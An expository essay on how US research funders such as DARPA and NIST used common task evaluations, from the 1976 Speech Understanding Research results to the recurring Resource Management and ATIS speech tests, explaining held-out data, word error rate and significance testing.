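# How funding agencies use common task evaluation to manage research programs

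## What is common task evaluation, and why would a research funder want it?

In common task evaluation, all research teams attempt the same task on the same data, and one evaluator scores them by the same measure. The method is best known from speech recognition and machine translation. In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States Department of Defense, began to build its programs in those fields around such tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, prepared and scored them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, adopted the method later.

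Common task evaluation is older than its use by government. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis. Highleyman worked on handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. DARPA turned the method into a tool for administering research. The linguist Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the data for these tests. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman (2016) describes the common task as a new way to organize and manage research, with a formal quantitative measure, shared training data and open competition between approaches.

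### The parts of the test

MNIST, a 1998 collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of single handwritten digits, illustrates the parts of a common task evaluation. The task is to name the digit in each image, from 0 to 9. Every team builds its system from the same training data, which are 60,000 of the images with the right answers attached. The other 10,000 images are the test set, and the measure is the share of them that a system names correctly. A funder would also want a baseline, the score of some reference method, to tell a good result from an easy task. Blind guessing gets about 10 percent. The best current methods reach about 99.87 percent, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, which is 13 mistakes in 10,000, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

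A common task evaluation needs a held-out test set, which the performers (the teams under contract) do not see until the evaluation. A score on data that a team has already seen is almost worthless as evidence. For example, a program that stored all 60,000 training images with their answers could score 100 percent on those images by looking each one up, but it could only guess the answer for a new image.

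MNIST lacks an independent evaluator, which matters to a funder. Anyone can download its test images along with the answers, so researchers score themselves and readers trust them to do it fairly. In a government program, an evaluator such as NIST withholds the answers from the teams. The teams run their systems on the test data and submit the output, and the evaluator scores all of it the same way. The evaluator does not compete and has no stake in which team wins.

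Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a reader treat a test score as an estimate of how a system would do on new cases of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the systems, they must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. The size of the test can affect which teams keep their funding. Suppose a funder sets a go/no-go target of 91 percent, a score fixed in advance that a team must reach to be continued. One team's system would get 90 percent of new digits right in the long run. On a test of 1,000 images, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point, and the team will pass by luck about one time in six. On 10,000 images, it will pass less than one time in a thousand.

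Even a sound score only estimates how well a system reads digits like those in the test. Concluding that the same system could read addresses on muddy parcels, or that the field is getting better at reading in general, requires a further inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each such inference needs its own assumptions and evidence.

### The agencies and their contracts

The Defense Department set up DARPA in 1958, under the name ARPA, in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. DARPA has no laboratories and pays companies and universities to do the research. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It mainly works on measurement, from units of length to reference materials. IARPA follows DARPA's model and is under the Director of National Intelligence.

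Much of this money is awarded through contracts rather than the grants that most academic scientists know. A grant usually supports a question the researcher proposed. Other scientists judge the proposal, the funder pays for a few years, and a researcher who works honestly and finds nothing has still met the grant's terms. Under a research contract, the agency says what it wants, and the performer owes it specified work, reports and often working software. The agency commonly splits the contract into funded phases of a year or two and commits itself only to the first. The later phases are options, which the agency can decline if it is dissatisfied with the work so far, without having to prove that the performer breached the contract.

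The program manager, typically a scientist or engineer who serves for a few years, makes most of these choices. The manager designs the program, writes the call for proposals, chooses the teams (with help from reviewers and subject to approval from above) and decides at the end of each phase which teams continue. A common plan, called down-selection, is to start with several teams and keep fewer in each later phase. The program manager's overseers are the agency's director, the parent department, budget officials and Congress. Any of them can shrink or end the program, whatever the manager thinks of the research.

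### Paying for work that one cannot judge

A research funder faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The funder pays for the work, but the researchers who do it know far more about how it is going. This is hard to manage in research because nobody can say beforehand how long success should take, so a lack of results could be due to a difficult problem, a bad approach or an idle team.

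Without a common test, a program manager with two speech recognition contractors cannot tell which is ahead, or whether either has improved since last year. One contractor might report 95 percent accuracy on a vocabulary of 100 words from a single speaker, while the other reports 80 percent on 1,000 words from ten speakers. If each chose its own recordings and its own way of counting errors, the results cannot be compared, even if both reports are truthful.

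The obvious remedies are weak. Expert reviewers can judge the work, but many of them belong to the same small field and depend on the same budget. A demonstration is vivid, but the team that gives it picks the examples. A finished product may take a decade. Researchers' own forecasts don't help either, because they can be sincere and still wildly optimistic. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research had strong DARPA support, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer.

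A program manager needs less technical judgment when there is a common test, because they can read a table of scores without following the mathematics behind each system. Someone who knows the field still has to use judgment to choose a good task and measure.

Funders use such scores for several purposes, and a test that serves one well can serve another badly. The simplest purpose is accountability, which means finding out whether a performer has delivered what it promised. A fixed target and honest scoring are enough for that. Down-selection depends on comparing teams whose scores are often close together, so the size of the test set and the fairness of the task to different approaches matter much more. Program managers also use scores to justify their programs to Congress or the agency's director. Like contractors dealing with a program manager, they are experts asking outsiders for more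 money. For this purpose, scores have to be comparable over several years and make sense to people who will never read a technical paper.

### Pierce's two criticisms

Program managers in speech and translation had particular reason to want this protection because their fields had a bad reputation. Much of that reputation goes back to John R. Pierce, an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company.

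By the mid-1960s the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had supported machine translation for about a decade. They had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in 1963, and in 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending at some $20 million over ten years and reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Georgetown University's project had tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but people had to correct the text. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

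The committee also had data on quality from a study by the American Institutes for Research. Readers of raw machine translations in physics were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. ALPAC's case against machine translation thus rested partly on the poor output and partly on the lack of a pressing need, and the committee acknowledged that it might have felt differently if there had been such a need.

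The ALPAC report's pages on demonstrations are the most telling for the history of testing. In January 1954, Georgetown and IBM had demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into tidy English sentences about crude oil and dynamite. ALPAC printed some of those sentences after recent translations of a space biology article by four systems, one of which had turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". The sentences from ten years earlier read better because they were simple or selected, while the biology article was ordinary scientific prose. ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". In terms of the digit example, the funders had seen no score on a held-out test set.

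ALPAC observed that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation", whether by people or machines, so funders could hardly have asked for a common evaluation. An appendix to ALPAC's report described an experiment in rating translations, run by committee member John Carroll, a psychologist. Hutchins (1996) judged that this appendix had as much impact as the report itself. ALPAC put practical methods of evaluation first on its list of translation work to support.

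ALPAC advised the government to support linguistics, including work with computers, as a science rather than abandon the field. It wanted people competent in linguistics to judge the work, whether or not it might lead to practical translation. In a statement, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on this, more than the average of $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work. He wrote the statement because of a fear that officials who read only the report would cut off support for computational linguistics altogether.

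Three years later Pierce wrote alone, and much more harshly, in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. The letter made a scientific argument and an accusation. The argument was that people understand speech by guessing what a speaker is saying from what they know, rather than by recognizing it sound by sound. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, repeats the letter's example of a native speaker who can follow talk on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner cannot. On this argument, a general speech typewriter would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and command of English. This forecast was too gloomy. By 2015 Furui, who had worked on speech recognition since 1970, could point to many useful systems, though none that he thought close to human ability.

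Pierce accused the researchers of misleading their funders. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. He said that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", without naming the exceptions. By his account, the typical researcher built an elaborate system, spent a great deal of money, and learned nothing certain, so the work did not amount to an experiment. Pierce added that glamour and deceit blinded the people who took the funds as much as the people who gave them. This makes his charge more useful to a funder than a plain allegation of fraud, because if researchers deceive themselves, hiring honest ones is no safeguard and the funder needs an outside check.

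### How much of the funding gap was Pierce's doing?

Liberman holds that these two texts caused a funding winter. The computational linguist Kenneth Church reports that, according to Liberman, the United States funded no research on machine translation or speech recognition from 1975 to 1986. Liberman gave these dates in talks about the merits of common tasks, a method in which he has a professional stake.

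The letter had its clearest effect inside Pierce's own company, Bell Laboratories. Furui writes that Pierce's verdict stopped speech recognition research there, and that the work resumed after a few years with a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. But Bell Laboratories was privately funded and Pierce held high office there, so this is poor evidence of the letter's effect on federal research funding.

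The decline in machine translation seems to have already begun. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, found that only a small number of American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". The translation firm Pangeanic, in a history on its blog, describes the ALPAC report's impact as exaggerated in some respects and mentions work that continued at Wayne State University.

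Pierce cannot have ended federal funding for speech research by himself, because DARPA started a large speech program in 1971, two years after his letter, and ran it until 1976, which overlaps with the first year of Liberman's gap. It is more plausible that he gave later officials a reason to refuse funding, which any new proposal then had to answer. When the DARPA program manager Charles Wayne restarted the funding in 1986, he made evaluation part of the program. Liberman wrote in an abstract for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) that DARPA's common tasks began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

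## What went wrong when DARPA set a target without a common test?

In 1971, DARPA started Speech Understanding Research, a program with a numerical target, a five-year deadline and several competing contractors, but no common test. Lea put its cost at $15 million in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* (1977). One system met the target, according to its builders, but DARPA did not directly continue the work. The three main contractors had each chosen a different task, so their final scores could not show whose approach was best.

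### The target

Before paying for any systems, DARPA asked a study group what was feasible. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Two members, Raj Reddy and William Woods, later led the work at Carnegie Mellon and at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), so some of the people who set the target had to meet it. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history with no named author, quotes the group's 1971 report. The group first considered a system that would handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. It concluded that three years was too short and proposed an easier system for 1976.

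Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reprint the final target in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system had to accept connected speech, meaning sentences spoken without pauses between the words. It had to understand many cooperative speakers of General American English, recorded in a quiet room with a good microphone, and could have "slight tuning" for each speaker. It had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a "highly artificial syntax" and a "highly constrained task", and make less than 10 percent semantic error. A semantic error is a mistake that changes what the computer does. If a system misses "please" but still retrieves the right documents, the sentence counts as correct.

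The group also limited how much computing a system could use. A system could take a few times as long as the speech itself on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second. That was nearly 300 times as fast as the machine on which Carnegie Mellon later ran its best system. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy interpreted the limit as about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

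The target was unusually definite for AI research at the time. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) write that government funders of that era gave the field huge grants with little oversight, and the speech program is at least a partial exception. But the study group did not specify how many speakers were "many", how much tuning was "slight" or how artificial the syntax could be, all of which determined how hard the task would be.

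The group foresaw the trouble this could cause. It asked for good public data for comparing systems, and warned that without such data "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis". The program followed this advice only in part. Lea's employer, the nonprofit Speech Communications Research Laboratory, analyzed the sounds in a shared set of 31 test sentences for the contractors. The laboratory also studied whether whole systems could be compared on a common task. But the contractors still finished the program with different tasks.

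### Four systems and three tasks

Four systems reached the final tests in September 1976. Carnegie Mellon built two, Harpy and Hearsay-II. BBN built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth with the Stanford Research Institute. The institute's own system never became fully operational with a large vocabulary.

All the designers had to deal with ambiguous sounds, and the ambiguities multiply. If a system cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", it has four candidates for a phrase like "tell Bob rings". Hearsay-II used independent programs that each covered one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or grammar. They wrote their guesses to a shared data structure called a blackboard, where other programs could extend the most promising ones. HWIM was broadly similar, but its designers fixed in advance which program would call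 which.

Harpy grew out of a systematic comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, which Bruce Lowerre described in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Its designers combined the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in advance into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours to compile. Each path through the network was the sequence of sounds in one permitted sentence. Harpy searched for the path that best matched the speech, and at every step it dropped paths that scored too far below the best one.

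Erman and colleagues reproduce the final scores from a 1979 survey by Lea, which they considered the best comparison available.

| System | Task | Vocabulary (words) | Branching factor | Test | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 9% or 26% | 85 |
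| HWIM | Travel planning | 1,097 | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | Data retrieval | 1,000 | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows to come next. Hearsay-II has two values because Carnegie Mellon ran it with two grammars, and its error was much higher with the looser one.

The error column alone could mislead a program manager into concluding that BBN and SDC had failed badly. Erman and colleagues call the systems "extremely difficult to compare". The tasks, speakers and recording conditions differed, and researchers had no agreed way to correct for this. Harpy and Hearsay-II also had about 20 training sentences from each speaker to tune them to that person's voice, while HWIM and SDC's system had none. None of the systems was mature, and Erman and colleagues thought more debugging would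 often have improved them substantially.

Some of the tests were also too small. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences. If the sentences count as independent draws, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 29 percent, so the system could have been well within the target or far outside it. Reddy, whose group built the system, reported a 16 percent error rate for the same simple grammar, from about 100 sentences of training data. Carnegie Mellon researchers had therefore published one figure that met the target and another that missed it.

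Only Harpy and Hearsay-II can be compared directly, because Carnegie Mellon tested them on the same task with the same data. Harpy was faster and more accurate. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, accepted this result and attributed it to three advantages. Harpy could keep more candidate sentences under consideration, it had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, and its builders had debugged it far more thoroughly, partly because it took little computation to run. They could not say exactly how much each advantage had contributed, so the test showed which system was better that September but not which design had more promise.

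### How a narrow grammar makes recognition easier

Erman and colleagues give a grammar with seven words. Every sentence begins with "please", followed by "help" or "show" and then by "me" or "us". A sentence with "show" ends in "everything" or "something". Without the grammar, a system would have to choose among seven words at each position, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 possible strings of four words. The grammar allows only six sentences. The system doesn't need to recognize "please", because nothing else can come first, and after that it never has to choose between more than two words.

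The same thing happens with large vocabularies. Suppose a system comparing the right word with any one wrong word picks the wrong one once in 1,000 times. At a branching factor of 33, it must reject 32 wrong words at each position. A seven-word sentence gives it 7 × 32 = 224 chances to make a mistake, so it will get 1 − 0.999²²⁴, or about 20 percent, of such sentences wrong. At HWIM's branching factor of 196, there are 1,365 chances and the error rate is about 74 percent, even though the system is just as good at telling words apart. This calculation is crude, since some words sound much more alike than others, but it shows how much the choice of grammar can change a score.

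An experiment with Hearsay-II on 34 sentences also suggests that grammar mattered at least as much as vocabulary. With 250 words and a tight grammar, the system's semantic error was 5.9 percent. Loosening only the grammar raised the error to 20.6 percent, while expanding only the vocabulary, to 1,011 words, raised it to 11.8 percent. These figures are rough because they represent just two, seven and four mistakes. The study group had set a number only for vocabulary, so a contractor could have met the target by narrowing the grammar until the task was easy enough.

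DARPA also could not have corrected the scores by adjusting for the branching factor. In the same experiment, the 1,011-word language allowed more next words on average than the loose 250-word one, but Hearsay-II made fewer mistakes on it. Erman and colleagues suggest that most of the choice in the larger language came at a few points in the sentence, while the smaller one had moderate uncertainty throughout. After the program ended, researchers at IBM proposed a better measure of difficulty, called perplexity, which accounts for how probable each next word is. In a 1983 paper, they called vocabulary size by itself "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty, as KubeDojo recounts.

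### Did Harpy meet the target?

The people closest to the program said that it had met its target. Reddy wrote that Harpy satisfied the original goals and exceeded some of them, and called the program one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget". Erman and colleagues, including Reddy, judged Harpy the only system that clearly met the specification. The program's own steering committee also declared success in its summary report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977). It put Harpy's sentence accuracy at 91 percent, presumably a stricter measure than semantic error because every word had to be right.

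The low error rate itself is unlikely to be due to chance. Five percent of 184 sentences is nine or ten mistakes, and a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would do that well at most about one time in fifty. Harpy also used less than a tenth of the computing allowed.

The doubts are about the terms that had no numbers. Harpy's test had five speakers, which is not obviously "many". Its tuning took 20 to 30 sentences from each speaker, and KubeDojo notes that later accounts disagree about whether this was slight or substantial. Tuning certainly mattered, since Reddy reports that in a separate test on strings of spoken digits, word error rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when Harpy used the same sound templates for all speakers. Carnegie Mellon's own accounts even give different branching factors for Harpy's grammar. Harpy met the numerical targets that the study group wrote down, but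 those targets left a lot of room for argument about how much it had achieved.

### The end of the program

Active development of Hearsay-II as a speech system stopped when the program ended in 1976. According to KubeDojo, DARPA did not immediately continue this line of research, despite Harpy's success. The evidence for any one of DARPA's possible reasons is circumstantial.

Some people around DARPA probably expected more than the study group had promised. Turn (1974), in *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND report for the agency, expected current research to make talking to computers technically and economically feasible in a few years. The study group had proposed only a research prototype, with a "moderate chance of success". On Carnegie Mellon's computer, Harpy took about 80 seconds to process one second of speech, at a cost of about five dollars a sentence. That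 was within the study group's budget, which assumed a much faster machine, but it was useless to anyone who wanted to give a computer spoken orders in 1976.

DARPA also seems to have found the results hard to interpret. In July 1977, ten months after the final tests, the agency and the armed services hired the Speech Communications Research Laboratory to review the program. Lea and the laboratory's director, June Shoup, read the contractors' reports and visited their sites to try to understand why some systems had succeeded more than others. They also asked each group what it would do with one more year or five. The review began after the program's money had been spent, and the reviewers were not independent, since their laboratory had been a contractor in the program. Dennis Klatt, who also published a review of the program in 1977, had belonged to the study group that set the target.

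The program arguably succeeded as research. Other groups soon adapted Hearsay-II's blackboard to interpret sensor data, images and protein crystals. According to Reddy, Dragon, one of the two systems behind Harpy, was the first to demonstrate the use of a Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, in understanding connected speech. IBM's researchers, who worked without DARPA money, also built their approach to speech recognition on Markov models.

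The final tests showed DARPA that one system had met a published target and the others had not, which KubeDojo argues made the results understandable to the agency. But KubeDojo supports the point with the error rates of Harpy and Hearsay-II, which came from the same university and shared a test. A program manager usually has to choose between organizations. BBN had a contract worth $1,041,261 for its part of the work, according to BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems*, and its system ended with an error rate of 56 percent on a much looser grammar than Harpy's. DARPA had no score for Harpy on BBN's travel-planning sentences, so it could not tell whether BBN had built a worse system or chosen a harder problem.

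## How did DARPA and NIST run a program around a recurring test?

When Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's funding for speech research in the mid-1980s, he built the program around a recurring test. About every eight months, all the contractors ran their systems on the same set of new recordings. NIST supplied the recordings and the rule for counting mistakes. The contractors then met to compare results and methods.

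Some researchers resented so much testing, but they may have had little choice. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of program could have won funding in the United States at the time. This is a judgment from inside the field, not a finding from budget records.

The tests took a long time to prepare. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of the new program to around 1986. *A Blueprint for a General Infrastructure for Natural Language Processing Systems Evaluation* (Blasband and Paroubek, 1999) says that DARPA started in 1984 and needed three years to design and run the first tests. If the earlier date is right, DARPA was already paying for this work during Liberman's funding winter. Both accounts fit NIST's record of a first test in March 1987.

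In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne wrote that DARPA wanted component technology that the Defense Department could quickly adapt to many applications, along with limited prototypes to demonstrate it. He wrote that the programs "emphasize objective performance evaluation". He named the data for the speech tests but no score that a contractor had to reach. DARPA's 1971 program, by contrast, fixed an error rate and let each contractor choose its own task.

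Wayne also planned the measurement before most of the research. When DARPA was just returning to machine translation in 1991, he made developing evaluation methods an important part of the initial phase. The tests would use "previously unseen, naturally occurring texts", which would rule out a repeat of the 1954 Georgetown demonstration.

### One round of the test

The contractors' first common task was Resource Management. People read aloud questions and commands for a database about naval ships, and the systems had to transcribe them. *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations* (Pallett, 1989) describes the vocabulary as nominally 1,000 words, about the size that the 1971 study group had demanded. Because the speakers read from a script, the evaluators knew what each was supposed to say. The script also made the task easier, since people hesitate and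 change their minds less when they read aloud than when they make up a sentence.

The standard training set for systems that had to work with any speaker had 40 sentences from each of 72 people, or 2,880 in all. Because teams used the same set, none could win simply by collecting more recordings. None of the 72 people spoke in the June 1988 test, so a system could not score well by learning the test speakers' voices. Teams could also enter systems trained on the test speakers' voices, which NIST scored as a separate category.

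Even delivering the data was hard. An hour of speech at the quality researchers used takes up about 115 megabytes, more than the hard disk of an ordinary personal computer could hold in the late 1980s. NIST (1989) used a CD-ROM to hold 4,200 sentences spoken by 420 people, taken from a separate collection called TIMIT. According to NIST, this was the first use of CD-ROM to store and transfer speech databases in the United States.

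NIST wrote down the procedure before the test, and the contractors discussed an outline at a DARPA meeting in the fall of 1986. The rules covered the choice of speakers and sentences, the permitted training data and the scoring method. They also covered the grammar, which had made the 1976 results hard to compare. In the October 1989 test, for example, BBN ran its system once with no grammar and once with a word-pair grammar, which lists the words that may follow each word. Other teams could run their systems under the same two conditions.

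For each test, NIST chose sentences it had not used before. In June 1988, the test of systems trained on the speaker's own voice used 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers. The teams then had a short time to run their systems, which left them less time to study the test sentences and adjust their systems to them. In a 1992 trial of a harder test, NIST sent two CD-ROMs to four sites on January 17, about a month before the workshop.

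The early tests still relied a good deal on trust. Contractors ran the systems on their own computers, so they had to have the test recordings. In the spring of 1988, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a test with the specified material and reported its own results. That June, NIST sent the sites its scoring software along with the recordings. By October 1989, BBN was submitting its system's transcripts to NIST. A dishonest team could have listened to the recordings and tuned its system to them, but it would have lost the advantage at the next test, when the sentences changed. A recurring test therefore offers some protection against cheating that a single final examination, like the one in 1976, does not.

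A workshop followed the scoring. Cieri and colleagues say that performers had to describe their innovations and the effect of each on their scores, so that others could adopt what worked. Bates (1993) describes the annual meeting as informal, highly interactive, and focused on very recent progress. The Resource Management papers contain an example of such an exchange. At the June 1990 workshop, two researchers, Soong and Huang, proposed an algorithm for finding a recognizer's several best guesses at a sentence, instead of only the top one. *Dragon systems resource management benchmark results* (1991) reports that by the February 1991 test, only eight months later, Dragon Systems, a competitor, had a modified version in its own recognizer.

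The participants also argued about the test itself and changed it for the next round. In June 1988, NIST for the first time accepted some confusions between homophones, such as "their" and "there", as correct. This was fairer, because nobody can tell such words apart by sound alone. But changing a test also makes its scores harder to compare with those of earlier years, because a system could now score better than in October 1987 without having improved.

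At least seven tests used the Resource Management task: March and October 1987, June 1988, February and October 1989, June 1990 and February 1991. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and SRI International took part in the early ones, and NIST expected a second MIT group and AT&T Bell Laboratories to join them in February 1989. By 1991 Wayne was planning to replace the task with a harder one, and by early 1992 several contractors had more than 80 hours of recordings for its successor.

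The first tests, in 1987, disappointed some participants. Blasband and Paroubek write that most developers had claimed recognition rates above 99 percent, and that the systems scored well below their developers' claims. Statistical methods also did better than methods that relied on hand-written knowledge about speech. According to Blasband and Paroubek, this settled the dispute between the two approaches, and investment moved to statistical methods. They were arguing for a similar program in Europe and give no error rates for 1987, so their account is better evidence for the direction of the results than for their size.

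### How NIST counted mistakes

The main score in these tests was the word error rate. A recognizer can make three kinds of mistake. It can put a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution), leave out a word (a deletion) or add a word that nobody said (an insertion). The formula is:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference transcript

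Suppose a speaker says "list the ships in the gulf" and the system writes "list ships on the old gulf". The system dropped the first "the", changed "in" to "on" and added "old". That makes three mistakes in a six-word sentence, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50 percent.

The software has to align the two sentences before it can count errors. Comparing them position by position would produce four errors, because the missing word shifts the next few words out of place. Scoring programs therefore search for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Two laboratories that aligned sentences differently could report different error rates for the same output, which is one reason it mattered that NIST developed a uniform procedure and gave everyone the same program.

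The word error rate is also stricter than the share of words that a system gets right, because it counts inserted words as errors. In one later experiment, a recognizer got 1,475 of 2,715 words right, replaced 951, missed 289 and inserted 133. It got 54.3 percent of the words right, but its word error rate was 1,373/2,715, or 50.6 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because of the insertions, which a team could hide by reporting only the share of words its system got right.

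The formula gives every word the same weight. A system that transcribes "the ship" as "a ship" gets the same penalty as one that transcribes "fifteen ships" as "fifty ships", although only the second mistake is likely to matter to a naval officer. The semantic error rate in DARPA's earlier program had allowed for this, but somebody had to decide which mistakes changed the meaning. A computer can calculate the word error rate from two strings of text without that judgment, which made it easy enough for researchers to use between the official tests as well.

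### Was the better system just lucky?

A system with a slightly lower error rate may not be the better one, because a test on another 300 sentences could reverse the order. NIST tested whether differences between systems could be due to chance, and it could detect smaller differences because the systems were tested on the same data.

One of its methods was McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the sentences that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose system A gets 240 of 300 sentences completely right and system B gets 225. Both get 210 right and both fail on 45, so those 255 sentences are left out. Of the remaining 45, A alone got 30 right and B alone got 15. If the systems were equally good, each of these sentences would be equally likely to favor A or B. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur only about 4 percent of the time, so A is probably better.

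If each team had used its own 300 sentences, the same scores would be much weaker evidence. The standard error of the difference between 80 and 75 percent would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 300), or 3.4 percentage points. Two equally good systems would differ by five points or more about one time in seven. When both systems are tested on the same easy and hard sentences, less of the difference comes from luck.

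Counts of wrong words need more care, because one mistake often causes another. A system that mishears a word may then choose a wrong neighbor to fit it, so two wrong words in a row are not two independent pieces of evidence. NIST dealt with this by cutting the speech into segments, separated by stretches that both systems had recognized correctly. For each segment, it subtracted one system's errors from the other's. If d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments, the test statistic is:

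z = d̄ / (s / √n)

If the systems were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose one system makes 30 more errors than the other over 200 segments. The average difference is 0.15 errors per segment. If the standard deviation of the differences is 1, z is 0.15 × √200, or about 2.1, which is just large enough to pass the test.

A program manager can still misread a table of pairwise significance tests. Comparing six systems takes 15 tests, so if all six were equally good, testing at the 5 percent level would produce 0.75 false differences on average.

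The number of speakers also limits what a test can establish. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) reports a test on new recordings from only four speakers, with 2,400 training sentences from each. The test had 480 sentences, 120 from each speaker, compared with 300 earlier. The larger test could detect smaller differences between systems on those four voices. But it was a worse guide to how the systems would do with other people than a test with 12 speakers, because one unusual voice would make up a quarter of the data.

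### From words to answers

DARPA added the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task because a military user would want a computer to act on what it hears. Systems had to use a database of Official Airline Guide information to answer spoken questions about flights. Blasband and Paroubek date the task from 1989 to 1995.

The researchers collected natural questions by letting people plan trips by talking to what appeared to be a working system. A hidden person, called the wizard, did the part that computers could not yet do. The speakers made up their questions as they went, so the recordings contained the pauses, false starts and loose grammar that Resource Management had avoided. By early 1989, NIST had formed a working group to adapt its procedures to this kind of speech.

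The evaluators compared each system's answer from the database with a reference answer, rather than trying to judge whether the system had understood the question. This let each team represent meaning however it liked, as long as its system returned the right flights. But the method worked only for questions that had a definite answer in the database, and people had to go through the recordings to decide which ones did.

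NIST also had to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Its main measure for ATIS counted a wrong answer as two errors and no answer as one. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one system answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 75 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines the other 20. The first has more correct answers, but its weighted error is 2 × 20 = 40, compared with 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 for the second. The weighting was a guess about what users would prefer, and it could determine which team came first.

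Recorded questions leave out part of what makes a conversation difficult. A traveler who gets a strange answer in real use will rephrase the question or give up, but the next question on a recording stays the same whatever the system does. Blasband and Paroubek distinguish technology evaluation, which measures performance on a simplified task, from usage evaluation, which measures how well a system serves people in its real setting. They note that a technology with good laboratory results may still fail in use. DARPA also kept paying for demonstrations, such as MIT's Voyager, which helped people find their way around Cambridge, Massachusetts. These demonstrations supplemented the common tests in Wayne's program.

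### Who did the work, and what did it cost?

NIST refereed the tests in DARPA's program and also helped to design and distribute the data. David Pallett led the work there. In its 1989 summary, NIST described this work as a project within DARPA's program, so it was independent of the contractors but less clearly independent of DARPA. That is enough independence to compare teams fairly, but a critic who suspected DARPA of choosing easy tests to make the whole program look good would want an evaluator more independent of DARPA.

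This arrangement soon could not handle the volume of data. Research groups kept much of the existing data to themselves or shared it on inconsistent terms, and the new statistical methods needed ever more. In a 1993 passage quoted by Cieri and colleagues, Mark Liberman and John Godfrey wrote that "not even the largest companies can easily afford enough" data. DARPA held an open competition for an organization to acquire and distribute language data. The University of Pennsylvania won, and the Linguistic Data Consortium began there in 1992.

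DARPA gave the consortium a seed grant on the condition that it become self-supporting. Members pay an annual fee and keep access to all data released that year, while others can buy licenses for many individual collections. The consortium only distributed data until 1995, when it began recording telephone conversations itself because existing suppliers could not easily meet the deadlines of DARPA's programs. By 2022 its catalog had more than 900 collections, which had served 91 research programs. A test set that one program had paid for could thus become training data for later ones, long after the original contracts had ended.

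Cost figures for DARPA's tests are hard to find, but Blasband and Paroubek report the costs of a French-language program of the 1990s. An association of French-speaking universities spent about 2 million euros over four years on six tasks, with two rounds of testing for each. That is about 167,000 euros per task and round, or roughly 24,000 euros per team, since an average of seven teams took part. The money went to the evaluators and data suppliers, and the teams received only a token subsidy for travel and for adapting their systems to the test.

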